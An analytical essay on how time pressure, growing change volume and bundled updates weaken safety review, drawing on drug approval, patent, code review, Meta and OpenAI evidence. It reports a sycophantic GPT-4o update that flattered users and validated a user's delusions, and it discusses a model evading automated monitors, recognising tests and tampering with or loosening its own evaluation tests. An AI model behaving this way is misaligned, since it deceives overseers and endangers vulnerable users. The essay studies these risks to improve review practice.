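These counts give odds ratios of about 2.2 for withdrawals and 1.4 for warnings, well below the 2012 estimates, although the FDA's figures don't adjust for differences between the drugs. With so few cases, neither gap is statistically significant. The withdrawal figures are based on eleven drugs. If one withdrawn drug moved from the first row to the second because its dates had been recorded wrongly, the gap between the withdrawal rates would halve.

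FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli made a similar complaint about the later study. In *Time Enough for Safety*, they argue that Carpenter and colleagues left out obvious confounding variables and used data with several clear errors. When the economists corrected the data and added variables, they found no robust or statistically significant link between time limits and later safety problems.

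*Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017) examined whether anything in a drug's original review could have predicted later safety problems. According to RAPS, a professional association for regulatory specialists, the sample had more than 200 drugs, of which 11 were later withdrawn and 30 received boxed warnings. How close the approval came to the deadline predicted neither outcome, but drugs that had priority review or already carried a boxed warning at approval had more problems.

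The FDA's economists have an interest in defending the agency, but their criticism of the data is reasonable. Their own null result is also weak, since a sample with 11 withdrawals could easily miss a doubling of the risk. The link between deadlines and safety problems could also be confounded, because drugs that raise difficult questions tend to stay under review until the deadline. Carpenter and colleagues tried to control for this by matching similar drugs, but they acknowledge that no observational study can rule out such explanations. The pile-up of approvals before deadlines looks real. The extra safety problems are plausible but unproven, and the sevenfold figure is probably too high, since small studies tend to overestimate the effects they detect.

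*Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, a broader comparison by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, found no significant difference in the rate of boxed warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. This finding and that of Carpenter and colleagues could both be true. The law brought money for reviewers as well as deadlines, and the FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. Average reviews could have stayed as good as before, or improved, while reviews finished at the last minute got worse.

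A deadline can harm a review only if it gives reviewers less time than they would otherwise take. Carpenter and colleagues give the example of a dean who limits professors to 30 minutes per term paper. Professors who already spend 15 minutes will carry on as before, but those who spend an hour will have to cut something. An AI team that needs three days for its tests loses nothing from a one-week deadline.

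### The December rush

Drug regulators also hurry when no law sets a deadline. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, studied approvals in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. They found that 18.64% of approvals came in December, more than double the average for any other month. Approvals also rose at month-ends, before Thanksgiving in the United States and before Lunar New Year in the Asian countries. None of these regulators had a formal year-end quota. Cohen and colleagues think officials were trying to finish pending work before these dates.

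This resembles an AI launch more closely than the statutory clock does, because an AI company mostly chooses its own dates.

Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects than comparable drugs approved in other months. The difference was larger when regulators had left more of the year's approvals until December. Cohen and colleagues checked whether officials were saving the hardest cases for the end of the year, and found that December drugs were no more novel than others. They also checked whether companies were timing risky applications to land in a busy month. US drugs expected to come up for a decision in December, based on their application dates, had no more adverse effects than the rest.

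The evidence has gaps. A popular drug gets more reports because more people take it, although the US result held after adjustment for market size. In the tightest comparison, the December effect was clear in Europe but only marginally significant in the United States.

Cohen and colleagues also estimate that rushed review causes at least 1,400 deaths a year. They multiply 77 December approvals by 1,200 adverse-effect reports per drug, take 20% of the result as excess, and assume that 7.6% of the excess reports are deaths. The figure is very rough because it treats every reported death as one the drug caused, when a report records only a suspicion.

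### Patent examiners who lose hours when they are promoted

Patent offices offer a cleaner test, because an examiner's allotted time changes for reasons unrelated to the application. US examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application, according to Frakes and Wasserman. Each promotion cuts the allowance by roughly 10 to 15%, and examiners at the highest grade get about half as long as those at the lowest.

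IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) reports that Frakes and Wasserman, using data on 1.4 million patent applications, found that examiners at grade 14 of the federal pay scale had a 29% higher grant rate than those at grade 7. This comparison alone doesn't show that time matters, since senior examiners differ from junior ones in other ways. Written Description (2014), a blog on patent research, cites earlier work by Lemley and Sampat, who found that more experienced examiners grant more patents, apparently not only because of which examiners stay in the job.

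Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed the same examiners through a series of promotions, each of which cut the hours they were allotted to review an application. Comparing examiners with their earlier selves removes fixed differences between people, such as a lenient temperament. Experience builds up gradually, so it is unlikely to explain a sudden change at promotion. After these promotions, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that doubling examination time would lower the patent office's overall grant rate by 19 percentage points.

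A promotion can also change other things, such as how closely a supervisor checks the work. Nor does a higher grant rate prove that decisions got worse. Frakes and Wasserman assume that examiners with enough time get the answer right on average, which would make the extra grants mostly mistakes. This assumption seems fair, but their argument depends heavily on it. Even so, their study is better evidence than the drug studies that the loss of time itself changes what reviewers do.

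Whether a deadline makes a review too lenient or too cautious depends on what happens if the reviewer doesn't finish. US law presumes that a patent application is valid, so an examiner must find a reason to reject it. An examiner who runs out of time before finding one is expected to grant the patent. A release review works the same way if the launch goes ahead unless a tester finds a problem. If staff must instead make the case that the model is safe, as Anthropic's older policy required before a model could stay at a lower level of protection, running out of time leads to more caution.

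### What extra testing time buys

Drug and patent reviewers mostly study evidence that already exists. Companies finish their clinical trials before they apply to the FDA, so a deadline limits how long officials can think about the results. But testers at an AI company produce much of their evidence during the review, so a shorter review gives them less evidence.

Suppose a model does something harmful once in every 10,000 uses, and each test is an independent draw from normal use. The chance that *n* tests all miss the behaviour is 0.9999^*n*, which is about 90% for 1,000 tests and 5% for 30,000. A team that runs 1,000 tests a day would therefore probably find nothing on the first day, but would have about an even chance of seeing the behaviour within a week.

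| Independent tests | Chance of missing a 1-in-100 behaviour | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 behaviour | Chance of missing a 1-in-10,000 behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | Under 0.01% | 37% | 90% |
| 10,000 | Practically zero | Under 0.01% | 37% |
| 30,000 | Practically zero | Practically zero | 5% |

A deadline that cuts the number of tests from 30,000 to 1,000 barely affects whether reviewers find common failures, but it makes them likely to miss rare ones. Rare failures still matter at scale, because a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 uses would happen about 100 times a day at a million daily uses.

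Testers who have seen no failures can also use the calculation in reverse, to estimate how high the failure rate could still be. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate *p* at which *n* tests would all pass only 5% of the time, so (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. For small *p*, this gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, known as the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A thousand tests without a failure therefore give an upper bound of about 0.3%, or one in 333, which is thirty times the rate in the example.

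Reviewers usually learn less than this from real tests. Ten thousand prompts made by rewording a hundred questions provide far less evidence than 10,000 independent tests. If grading catches only half of the failures, 30,000 tests have a 22% chance of missing the behaviour instead of 5%. There may also be many harmful behaviours to find. If there are twenty unrelated ones, each with a one in 10,000 chance of appearing in a test, 30,000 tests have about a 64% chance of missing at least one. All these figures assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which is doubtful if it can recognise a test.

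Testers have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once in 300 tests if they stage a tempting scenario that raises its rate to one in 100. If they see it, they know that the model can do it, but not how often it will in ordinary use. They also need time to think of the scenario.

Medicine has the same problem with rare events. Most of the main trials behind new drug approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients, so even a trial with no cases of a side effect can't rule out a rate of about one in 333. In a 2017 study, Schick and colleagues concluded that later safety problems may be unavoidable with the data reviewers now have. Giving reviewers another month with the same data wouldn't change that. An extra month before an AI model's release can add evidence if the company uses it to run new tests.

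### The cost of waiting

Congress imposed the drug deadlines because slow review harms people too. Average FDA review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News. A patient with no other treatment can die waiting an extra fourteen months. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, says strict standards also lead to fewer new drugs, because a long and expensive approval process discourages companies from developing them.

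Before 1992, an FDA official who approved a dangerous drug could expect blame, while the patients who died waiting for a good one mostly went unnoticed. The deadline set that year gave the FDA a reason to care about delay, but it may have overcorrected. Some AIDS activists who had campaigned for faster approval later regretted it, and one complained that they had helped put toxic drugs on the market without rigorous evidence that the drugs worked.

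None of the drug studies settles whether the faster system was worse overall. Carpenter and colleagues say that deadlines may still have done more good than harm. Cohen and colleagues point out that if regulators are generally too cautious, rushed approvals could improve welfare despite the extra adverse effects. They add that this would be a reason to loosen standards all year rather than only in December.

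Delaying a release can also harm AI users, but how much depends on the release. Most people lose very little if a slightly better chatbot arrives a week late, while delaying an update that repairs a dangerous fault leaves everyone exposed to it for another week. A review rule that treats both releases the same way will be wrong for one of them.

### How far the evidence carries over to AI

AI companies seem to face incentives similar to those of drug regulators. A company that misses a launch date disappoints customers and investors immediately, while a harmful behaviour may surface months later or never be traced to a short review. An approval also gives an organisation something to announce. Cohen and colleagues think this is partly why hurried regulators approve drugs instead of rejecting them, and a product launch is a much bigger announcement for an AI company than a drug approval is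 for the FDA.

AI reviewers may well be under more pressure than FDA reviewers. They work for the company that sells the model, whereas FDA officials don't profit from the drugs they approve. They also get far less time, with testers of some AI models reporting that they had days, compared with six months for the shortest FDA deadline in these studies. The products, reviewers and timescales are so different that the odds ratios from the drug studies can't be used as estimates for AI.

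AI companies can usually move their own deadlines, which the FDA could not, and they can roll back a deployed system much faster than a drug maker can recall tablets. Fast rollback makes a quick review more defensible when the likely harms are small and easy to spot. But rollback depends on someone noticing the problem, and it can't undo a cyberattack that the model has already helped with or stop people from using weights that have been published or stolen.

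Cohen and colleagues propose a "holding tank", in which regulators would look again at drugs approved during a rush before those drugs reached the market. An AI company could do something similar by limiting a hurried release to a small group of users until reviewers had checked it again without a launch deadline. Cohen and colleagues also suggest capping each month's approvals at twice the average of the previous eleven months, which would stop the work from piling up.

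## What happens to review when changes become larger and more frequent?

Reviewers can run short of time even without a deadline, because more work arrives than before. The best records of this come from software companies, where a developer who wants to change shared code usually submits a pull request, which a colleague reads before it is merged. The review software logs who looked at the change, what they wrote and how long it waited, so researchers can measure review depth, which nobody outside an AI company can do for a model release.

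Reviewers can't read a model's weights line by line, so these results apply most directly to the code around a model, including classifiers, routing, tools and the software that runs the evaluations.

### Three million lines at Cisco

The best-known figures on the size of reviews come from Smart Bear, a company that sells review software. Over ten months ending in May 2006, 50 developers at Cisco used its tool to review every change to a teleconferencing product before it entered the codebase. Smart Bear analysed the results, which covered 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines, according to its article on CM Crossroads.

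Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, reported that developers reviewed code best at about 300 lines an hour or less, and that their effectiveness dropped sharply after about an hour. Smart Bear used this to advise reviewing no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time. It claimed that a reviewer who did so over 60 to 90 minutes would find 70 to 90% of the defects. That yield is an estimate, because nobody knew how many defects the code contained.

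Cisco's own reviews, however, averaged 1,280 lines each (3.2 million lines across 2,500 reviews), which would take more than four hours at 300 lines an hour. Either a few very large reviews pulled up the average, or developers often read much faster than Smart Bear recommended.

The defect data are also weak. According to Conley, a blogger who worked through the study, the records in the review tool weren't wholly reliable, so the analysts drew 300 of the 2,500 reviews at random and used the discussions to count defects. They defined a defect as any change to the code that wouldn't have happened without the review. They reported defects per 1,000 lines, which can fall in large changes even if reviewers miss nothing, because a long change may include generated files or repeated edits with few faults. Reading speeds also varied widely, sometimes between people reading the same code, and the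 analysts found no clear explanation.

Smart Bear had an interest in showing that teams should do many small reviews with a tool. Its advice is still plausible, because reviewers get tired, but the figure of 300 lines an hour is a rule of thumb from one product team twenty years ago.

The number of defects found in review is also a poor measure of how dangerous they are. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius classified 388 defects from nine industrial reviews and 371 from 23 student reviews. Three quarters of the defects did not affect the software's visible behavior, and fixing them made the code easier to understand and change. A hurried reviewer could therefore keep finding many defects while missing the few that would cause an outage.

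Later research at large companies looked more at how people use review than at how many faults it catches. In *Modern Code Review*, Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018) studied review at Google using 12 interviews, a survey with 44 respondents and logs of 9 million reviewed changes. They describe a lightweight process that Google had refined over years. They also asked developers why they review and how satisfied they are, but 44 survey answers are few for a company of that size, and satisfied developers may still miss faults. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, Bird and Bacchelli found that developers and managers at Microsoft mainly wanted reviews to find defects, but the reviews were less about defects than they expected. Reviews also spread knowledge of the code among colleagues.

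### Files at the bottom of the list

A larger change usually touches more files, and reviewers don't give them equal attention. The most popular review tools list files alphabetically. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and Çalikli, 2022) analysed comments on 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects and found that files near the top received more comments, even after controlling for other explanations, such as the number of lines added to a file.

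The pattern could be harmless if developers name their files so that the important ones come first, so Fregnan and colleagues tested the effect of position in an experiment. They planted two types of defect in different files and switched the files' positions. Participants had 64% lower odds of finding one type when its file came last instead of first. Position made no difference to whether they found the other type.

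A later paper, *Does Order Matter?* (2026), misstates the result as a defect in the first file being 64% more likely to be detected. The 64% is the drop in the odds of detection from the first file to the last. If half the reviewers would find a defect in the first file, the odds are 1 to 1. Cutting them by 64% leaves 0.36 to 1, so about 26% would find it in the last file, which makes detection almost twice as likely in the first.

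The same paper rightly notes that a comment in the larger dataset shows that somebody paid attention, but not that the review worked. The experiment addresses that objection, but one of its two results was null, so the effect depends on the kind of fault. Files are also listed alphabetically rather than by risk, so in a change of thirty files, a file's name may affect how carefully anyone reads it. Developers make this worse when they mix unrelated edits into one change.

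### A company doubles its output

AI coding tools have made changes larger and more frequent. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies an unnamed mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by pull requests merged per engineer. The company gave them unlimited use of commercial AI tools.

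The dataset covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The 564 developers who were active for at least three months wrote an average of 21.2 pull requests each per month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61. By the end of the period, the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

He et al. attribute only part of the increase to AI. When they compared developers' output with their own earlier output and removed company-wide trends, they estimated a gain of about 1.46 times. Reviewers still had to handle all the extra work, whatever caused it.

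Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times the baseline, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The company coped mostly by automating.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer kept writing comments on about three reviews a month and roughly doubled the number of approvals without comment. This suggests that reviewers could read only a fixed number of changes carefully and approved the rest with little scrutiny, although some silent approvals may have followed a close look. The falling review percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests grew so much. If the share without human review rose from 11% to 32% while the total grew to 3.1 times its earlier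 size, about nine times as many pull requests went without human review.

Careful review also stayed slow. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received human comments took at least 63 hours from first edit to merging. That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall times still recovered because fewer pull requests received human comments.

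However, after the order to double output, pull requests with the AI label received about 9% more human comments than similar ones by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. So reviewers had less attention for all code, and weren't ignoring AI-written code more than other code.

### What the flat merge and revert rates can show

None of the company's usual statistics showed this. The share of pull requests merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call essentially flat, and the share that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) declined slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-labelled pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature, after the researchers adjusted for how busy the developers were.

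These figures are decent evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse. If reviewers had begun approving a lot of obviously broken code, someone would have had to undo it.

Merge and revert rates are poor evidence of review depth. A merge rate depends on how strict the reviewers are as well as on the code, and lenient reviewers merge more. A revert happens only after a fault gets past review and someone notices it. Suppose 10 of every 100 changes contain a serious fault and reviewers miss 2 of them. Later, better tools leave only 4 faulty changes in every 100, but reviewers still miss 2. The revert rate stays the same if people notice and revert the same share of missed faults, even though reviewers now miss half the faults instead of a fifth.

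Some faults also take a long time to cause trouble. Code with a security hole can work normally until somebody attacks it. As He and colleagues acknowledge, their measures cover a short period and miss defects, incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain. They had no records of outages or of which files later needed repair. The label may also favour safer changes.

The harms that reviewers at AI companies worry about are mostly rare or slow to surface. A company's rollback rate could therefore stay low even if its reviewers had stopped reading the changes, so a low rate doesn't prove that its reviews are thorough.

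The study covers one company with unusually generous AI budgets, and its review figures describe changes over time without a comparison company. Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 61% of pull requests written by AI agents in popular repositories had no recorded review, though some maintainers may have looked at them without leaving a record. Agents wrote 72% of the review comments on the remaining pull requests.

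*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code for AI research and development from 224 organisations. It counts a pull request as reviewed if a human other than the author formally reviewed it. The review rate stayed at about 80% for pull requests without signs of AI use. It was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with such signs, but weighting the analysis by contributor removed the gap, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among people who ran fleets of agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before agentic tools were in use, to below 30%. Their rate was already low before they had these tools, so some of the difference between them and other contributors comes from who they are and how they work. The later fall is worrying if public repositories reflect what happens inside the companies.

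### A hundred hours of review

A team with 100 hours to review 100 changes can spend an hour on each. If the number of changes rises to 209, the same proportion by which output per developer grew at He's company, the team has about 29 minutes for each. The company's totals give almost the same result. It had 1.5 times the reviewers for 3.1 times the changes, which is equivalent to 150 hours for 310 changes, or about 29 minutes each.

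Whether 29 minutes is enough depends on the size of the change. At Smart Bear's 300 lines an hour, a reviewer needs about 12 minutes for the median pull request of 61 lines, so halving an hour of review still leaves enough time. A change of 500 lines needs an hour and 40 minutes. At He's company, the share of changes at least that long rose from 10% to 14%. Halving review time therefore does the most harm on large changes, which were already the riskiest to rush.

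A team doesn't have to spread its hours evenly. It has several ways to handle the 209 changes:

| Choice | Time per change | Changes nobody reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Spread 100 hours evenly | 29 minutes | 0 |
| Keep to an hour each | 1 hour | 109 |
| Spend 10 minutes on each of 167 routine changes and share the rest among 42 others | 10 minutes, or about 1 hour 43 minutes | 0 |
| Find another 109 hours of reviewers' time | 1 hour | 0 |

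Sorting the changes looks like the best choice for a team that can't hire, because the 42 riskier changes get more time than they did before the volume doubled. But someone must decide which changes are routine before anyone has looked at them closely, and a dangerous change mislabeled as routine gets only ten minutes. Hiring avoids that problem, though new reviewers need time to learn the system, and the people who know it best are often the ones writing the changes.

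### Reviewing with AI

A fifth choice for companies is to have AI do some of the reviewing. In the developer survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), only 1% of respondents had no experience of AI in review. Seventy-nine percent used it to understand a pull request or guide their reading. Between 39% and 46% used it to draft comments that a person then checked, and between 13% and 23% let it comment on its own. A quarter used it to decide which parts of a change deserved attention.

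AI review did not solve the volume problem. The interviews suggest that people adopted it because they already had too much to read, though the survey's correlations can't establish causes. AI review also adds to reviewers' reading, since 89% of survey respondents said they check whether AI comments on the pull requests they review are valid.

An AI company may use a model to help review that same model. Anthropic's staff, short of time, had Claude Opus 4.6 debug the software that evaluated it. A misaligned model could in principle have tampered with the tests meant to detect its misalignment. Anthropic also warned that, with timelines still compressed, "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand."

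Anthropic gave two reasons for judging the risk low. It believed that models trained by its current methods were unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own, and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The second reason is only partly circular. The model had helped to repair some of the tests Anthropic relied on, but Anthropic also had reports from outside testers and from staff who had used the model, and these presumably didn't all depend on the same software. However, Anthropic also reported in the card that Opus 4.6 had become better at completing suspicious side tasks without being noticed by automated monitors, so a clean result from a monitor was somewhat weaker evidence than it had been for earlier models.

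The low-risk judgement was probably right for Opus 4.6, but it covers only deliberate interference, and an ordinary mistake could do similar damage. Suppose a test crashes the night before a decision, and the model gets it running by loosening the rule that marks an answer as dangerous. The results now look better, and a tired engineer who sees the error message disappear has little reason to read the fix closely.

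Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, review the alignment assessment for Claude Opus 4.7, and the system card reports that this review noted time pressure. Using AI this way is safer than letting it edit the tests, because a bad criticism leaves the evidence unchanged and people can ignore it. It also gives outsiders a criticism to read alongside the company's account. But Anthropic built both the reviewer and the model under review, and a written criticism can't delay a launch unless a person acts on it. Anthropic's experience with the 24-hour test of Mythos Preview suggests that more automated checking doesn't make up for too little time in real use.

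### Meta's instant decisions

Meta has gone furthest in automating review, though for product features rather than new frontier models. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, NPR, May 2025) reported that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its product risk assessments. Until then, human reviewers had to approve product and feature updates before release. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" that lists the risks and the requirements it must meet. The team itself then confirms that it has met them. Human review is still available, for example for new kinds of risk, but no longer happens by default.

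Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people still handled "novel and complex issues" and that it audited the automated decisions. But the documents NPR saw showed that Meta was considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people and violent content. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, supported some automation but pointed out that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts, and that Meta judges product teams partly on how fast they launch. He said earlier self-assessments had sometimes become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. Most of the other critics were anonymous current or former employees.

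Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, called the reporting a mischaracterisation. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said, according to *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. People would write rules in advance, for instance on how a product must delete data. The system would apply those rules and send a human anything it flagged or the rules didn't cover.

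Sherman also confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decisions, and said the process would start with privacy, AI governance, youth protection, and safety and security. The two accounts therefore agree on most of how the process works, but differ on whether a system that applies human-written rules counts as making the decision. It matters more whether the system can identify a case its rules don't fit, and it has to do that from answers written by a team that wants to launch.

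In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation (Shibu, 2025, *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*). Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* puts the number at more than 100, based on press reports. Michel Protti, the executive in charge of product compliance, told staff that Meta had moved from bespoke manual reviews to a more consistent automated process and didn't need as many roles. The cuts weaken the assurance that automation would free people for the hard cases, since some of those people left, but they don't show that the remaining staff are too few.

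By March 2026 Meta was describing the programme as a success, though all the claims reported here are its own. Meta's *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026) reports that the company conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year. Experts used to spend hours gathering information and filling in forms before a review could begin, and AI now fills in key documents in advance. PYMNTS's *Meta Deploys AI to Accelerate and Enhance Risk Review During Product Development* reports Meta's claims that it also finds risks earlier and applies safeguards more consistently.

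Automating the forms seems clearly worthwhile, but automating the decision is harder to defend at that scale. If Meta ran 20,000 reviews a year, automated 90% of them, and wrongly treated 1% of the automated ones as routine, 180 risky launches a year would skip human review. Human reviewers make mistakes too, and nobody has published a comparison showing which process makes more.

### More coverage, less understanding

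The case for AI review is that it can find more faults overall by covering more changes, even if it misses more in each one. At He's company, people left comments on 21% of pull requests and AI reviewed 84%. Suppose a careful human finds 80% of the faults in a change and the AI finds 40% (both rates are invented). If faults are spread evenly across pull requests, the humans would find about 17% of all faults and the AI about 34%. The AI would find more as long as it caught over a quarter of what a careful human catches in the same change. It also doesn't get tired after an hour or pay less attention to a file because of its place in alphabetical order, although long inputs can cause problems for models too.

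How much a second reviewer helps depends on how often both reviewers miss the same faults. If each misses a fault with probability *m*, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, both miss it with probability *m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*). With *m* at 30%, two independent reviewers both miss 9% of faults. This rises to 19.5% at a correlation of 0.5 and to 30% at a correlation of 1, where the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed.

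Human colleagues who trained together share blind spots, but the overlap is probably greater when an AI model reviews a change written by a copy of itself, because both copies learned from the same data and may make the same wrong assumption about what the code should do. A model from another company might help, but many developers train on similar material. A company could measure the overlap by planting known faults and counting how many each reviewer misses and how many both miss. Without that measurement, an AI review should not count as a full second opinion.

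The loss of understanding is harder to measure and may matter more. A person who reviews a change learns how the system works, and needs that knowledge later when something breaks and the company must decide what to roll back. Someone who approves a change because an AI found no problems learns very little. AI can also help people understand code they would otherwise have skimmed, and most developers in the *Level Up!* survey used it that way. AI's net effect on understanding presumably depends on whether people read its explanation before looking at the change or instead of looking at it.

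He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, decide in advance which changes can go in without human review, and keep track of code that people no longer read. An AI company that follows this advice should be especially reluctant to exempt its evaluation software from human review, because a fault there can distort the results reviewers use to judge everything else.

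## What goes unseen when many changes ship in one update?

Reviewers can examine every change in an update carefully and still miss a fault that appears only when the changes run together. A company takes this risk whenever it uses change bundling, the practice of combining separately developed changes into one release and approving it as a whole. Bundling also makes it harder to find the cause of a problem and to undo one change without losing the others. The best-documented example is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days.

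### OpenAI's routine checks

The update made ChatGPT sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects examples from users. In one, a user said they had stopped taking medication and could hear radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

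OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. To make an update like this, it trains a pretrained model on examples of ideal responses, then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals to score the model's responses. The signals cover correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, among other things, and their relative weights shape how the model behaves. Engineers test many small adjustments to this process separately, then combine them into a single model.

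OpenAI then ran four kinds of check on the combined model:

- offline evaluations, which are sets of test questions on maths, coding, chat performance and personality
- spot checks, or "vibe checks", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves
- safety evaluations, which could block a launch but mostly covered harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes topics such as suicide and health
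- small A/B tests, which give some users the new version and compare their ratings, preferences and usage with those of users on the old one

OpenAI also measured hallucination (invented facts) and deception, but it used the results more to track progress than to stop a release.

The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

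OpenAI called this an early assessment and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that teams at the company examined what went into the update and blamed one element, the heavy weight training gave to exchanges users had liked. Both accounts could be right if the feedback signal caused most of the problem and the other changes added to it. Georgetown Law also quotes an OpenAI model designer, Aidan McLaughlin, who wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects, so a prompt change may have contributed too. Neither OpenAI nor the Times gives results for the model with one change removed, which would be the direct way to measure that change's effect.

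### "Slightly off"

OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, though staff had discussed the risk for a while. The Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, includes an instruction not to be sycophantic. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work wasn't part of the release process. Anthropic developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, according to the Times.

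Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of them anonymously. They report that engineers made many candidate versions, kept the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores, and gave those to some users. One version, called HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day, according to four employees. But Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate people. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

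OpenAI describes a weaker warning. It says some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, some were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. OpenAI had an interest in making the warning look vague, though the employees may also have had an interest in making it look clear. In both accounts, OpenAI launched the model because users in the A/B test liked it, a decision the company later called wrong. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, thought this was the biggest miss (Willison 2025, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*). Who made the decision is less clear. Georgetown Law listed that among its open questions, and The Decoder, retelling the Times story, attributes the decision only to management.

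The A/B test was a particularly bad check for flattery. OpenAI had trained the model partly on user approval and then used user approval to judge it, so flattery would have raised its score in both training and testing. Testing HH on ten times as many users would have measured more precisely how much people liked it, but still wouldn't have shown why they did.

### A rollback to another sycophantic version

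OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and completed it on Friday. Staff watched early usage over the weekend and by Sunday could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday they started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid breaking anything else.

OpenAI returned users to a version from late March, known internally as GG, which was also sycophantic. Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to the Times, OpenAI kept GG because it had gains in maths, science and coding that an older version lacked. Bundling had made the rollback harder because the improvements and the flattery were in the same set of weights, so OpenAI could not remove the flattery and keep the improvements.

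The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. These cases can't be attributed to the April update, which reached all users for only a few days, and the reporting doesn't establish that the chatbot caused them. But they suggest why OpenAI shouldn't have treated a problem with the chatbot's tone as minor.

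### What OpenAI promised

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first and shorter explanation, OpenAI said it would revise how it used feedback to give long-term satisfaction more weight. In its fuller account, it also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with behaviour, including hallucination, deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches over such problems on the basis of staff judgement, even when A/B results looked good. It would sometimes run an "alpha" phase with volunteers, and it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. OpenAI had not proactively announced the April update because it expected the change to be subtle.

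Georgetown Law wrote in July 2025 that outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had carried out these reforms, because it had published only high-level summaries and had not arranged independent verification. Later evidence shows more about how OpenAI's models behave than about how it reviews changes. GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusions. Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists found that it detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o did. But in October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" over competitive pressure, and a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. He told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, so OpenAI still faced the pressure that had favoured HH.

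OpenAI's hold on GPT-6.1 Astra over its behaviour comes closest to the promised kind of block. But it is a single case that followed serious security incidents, so it doesn't show that a vague complaint about tone would now stop a popular update.

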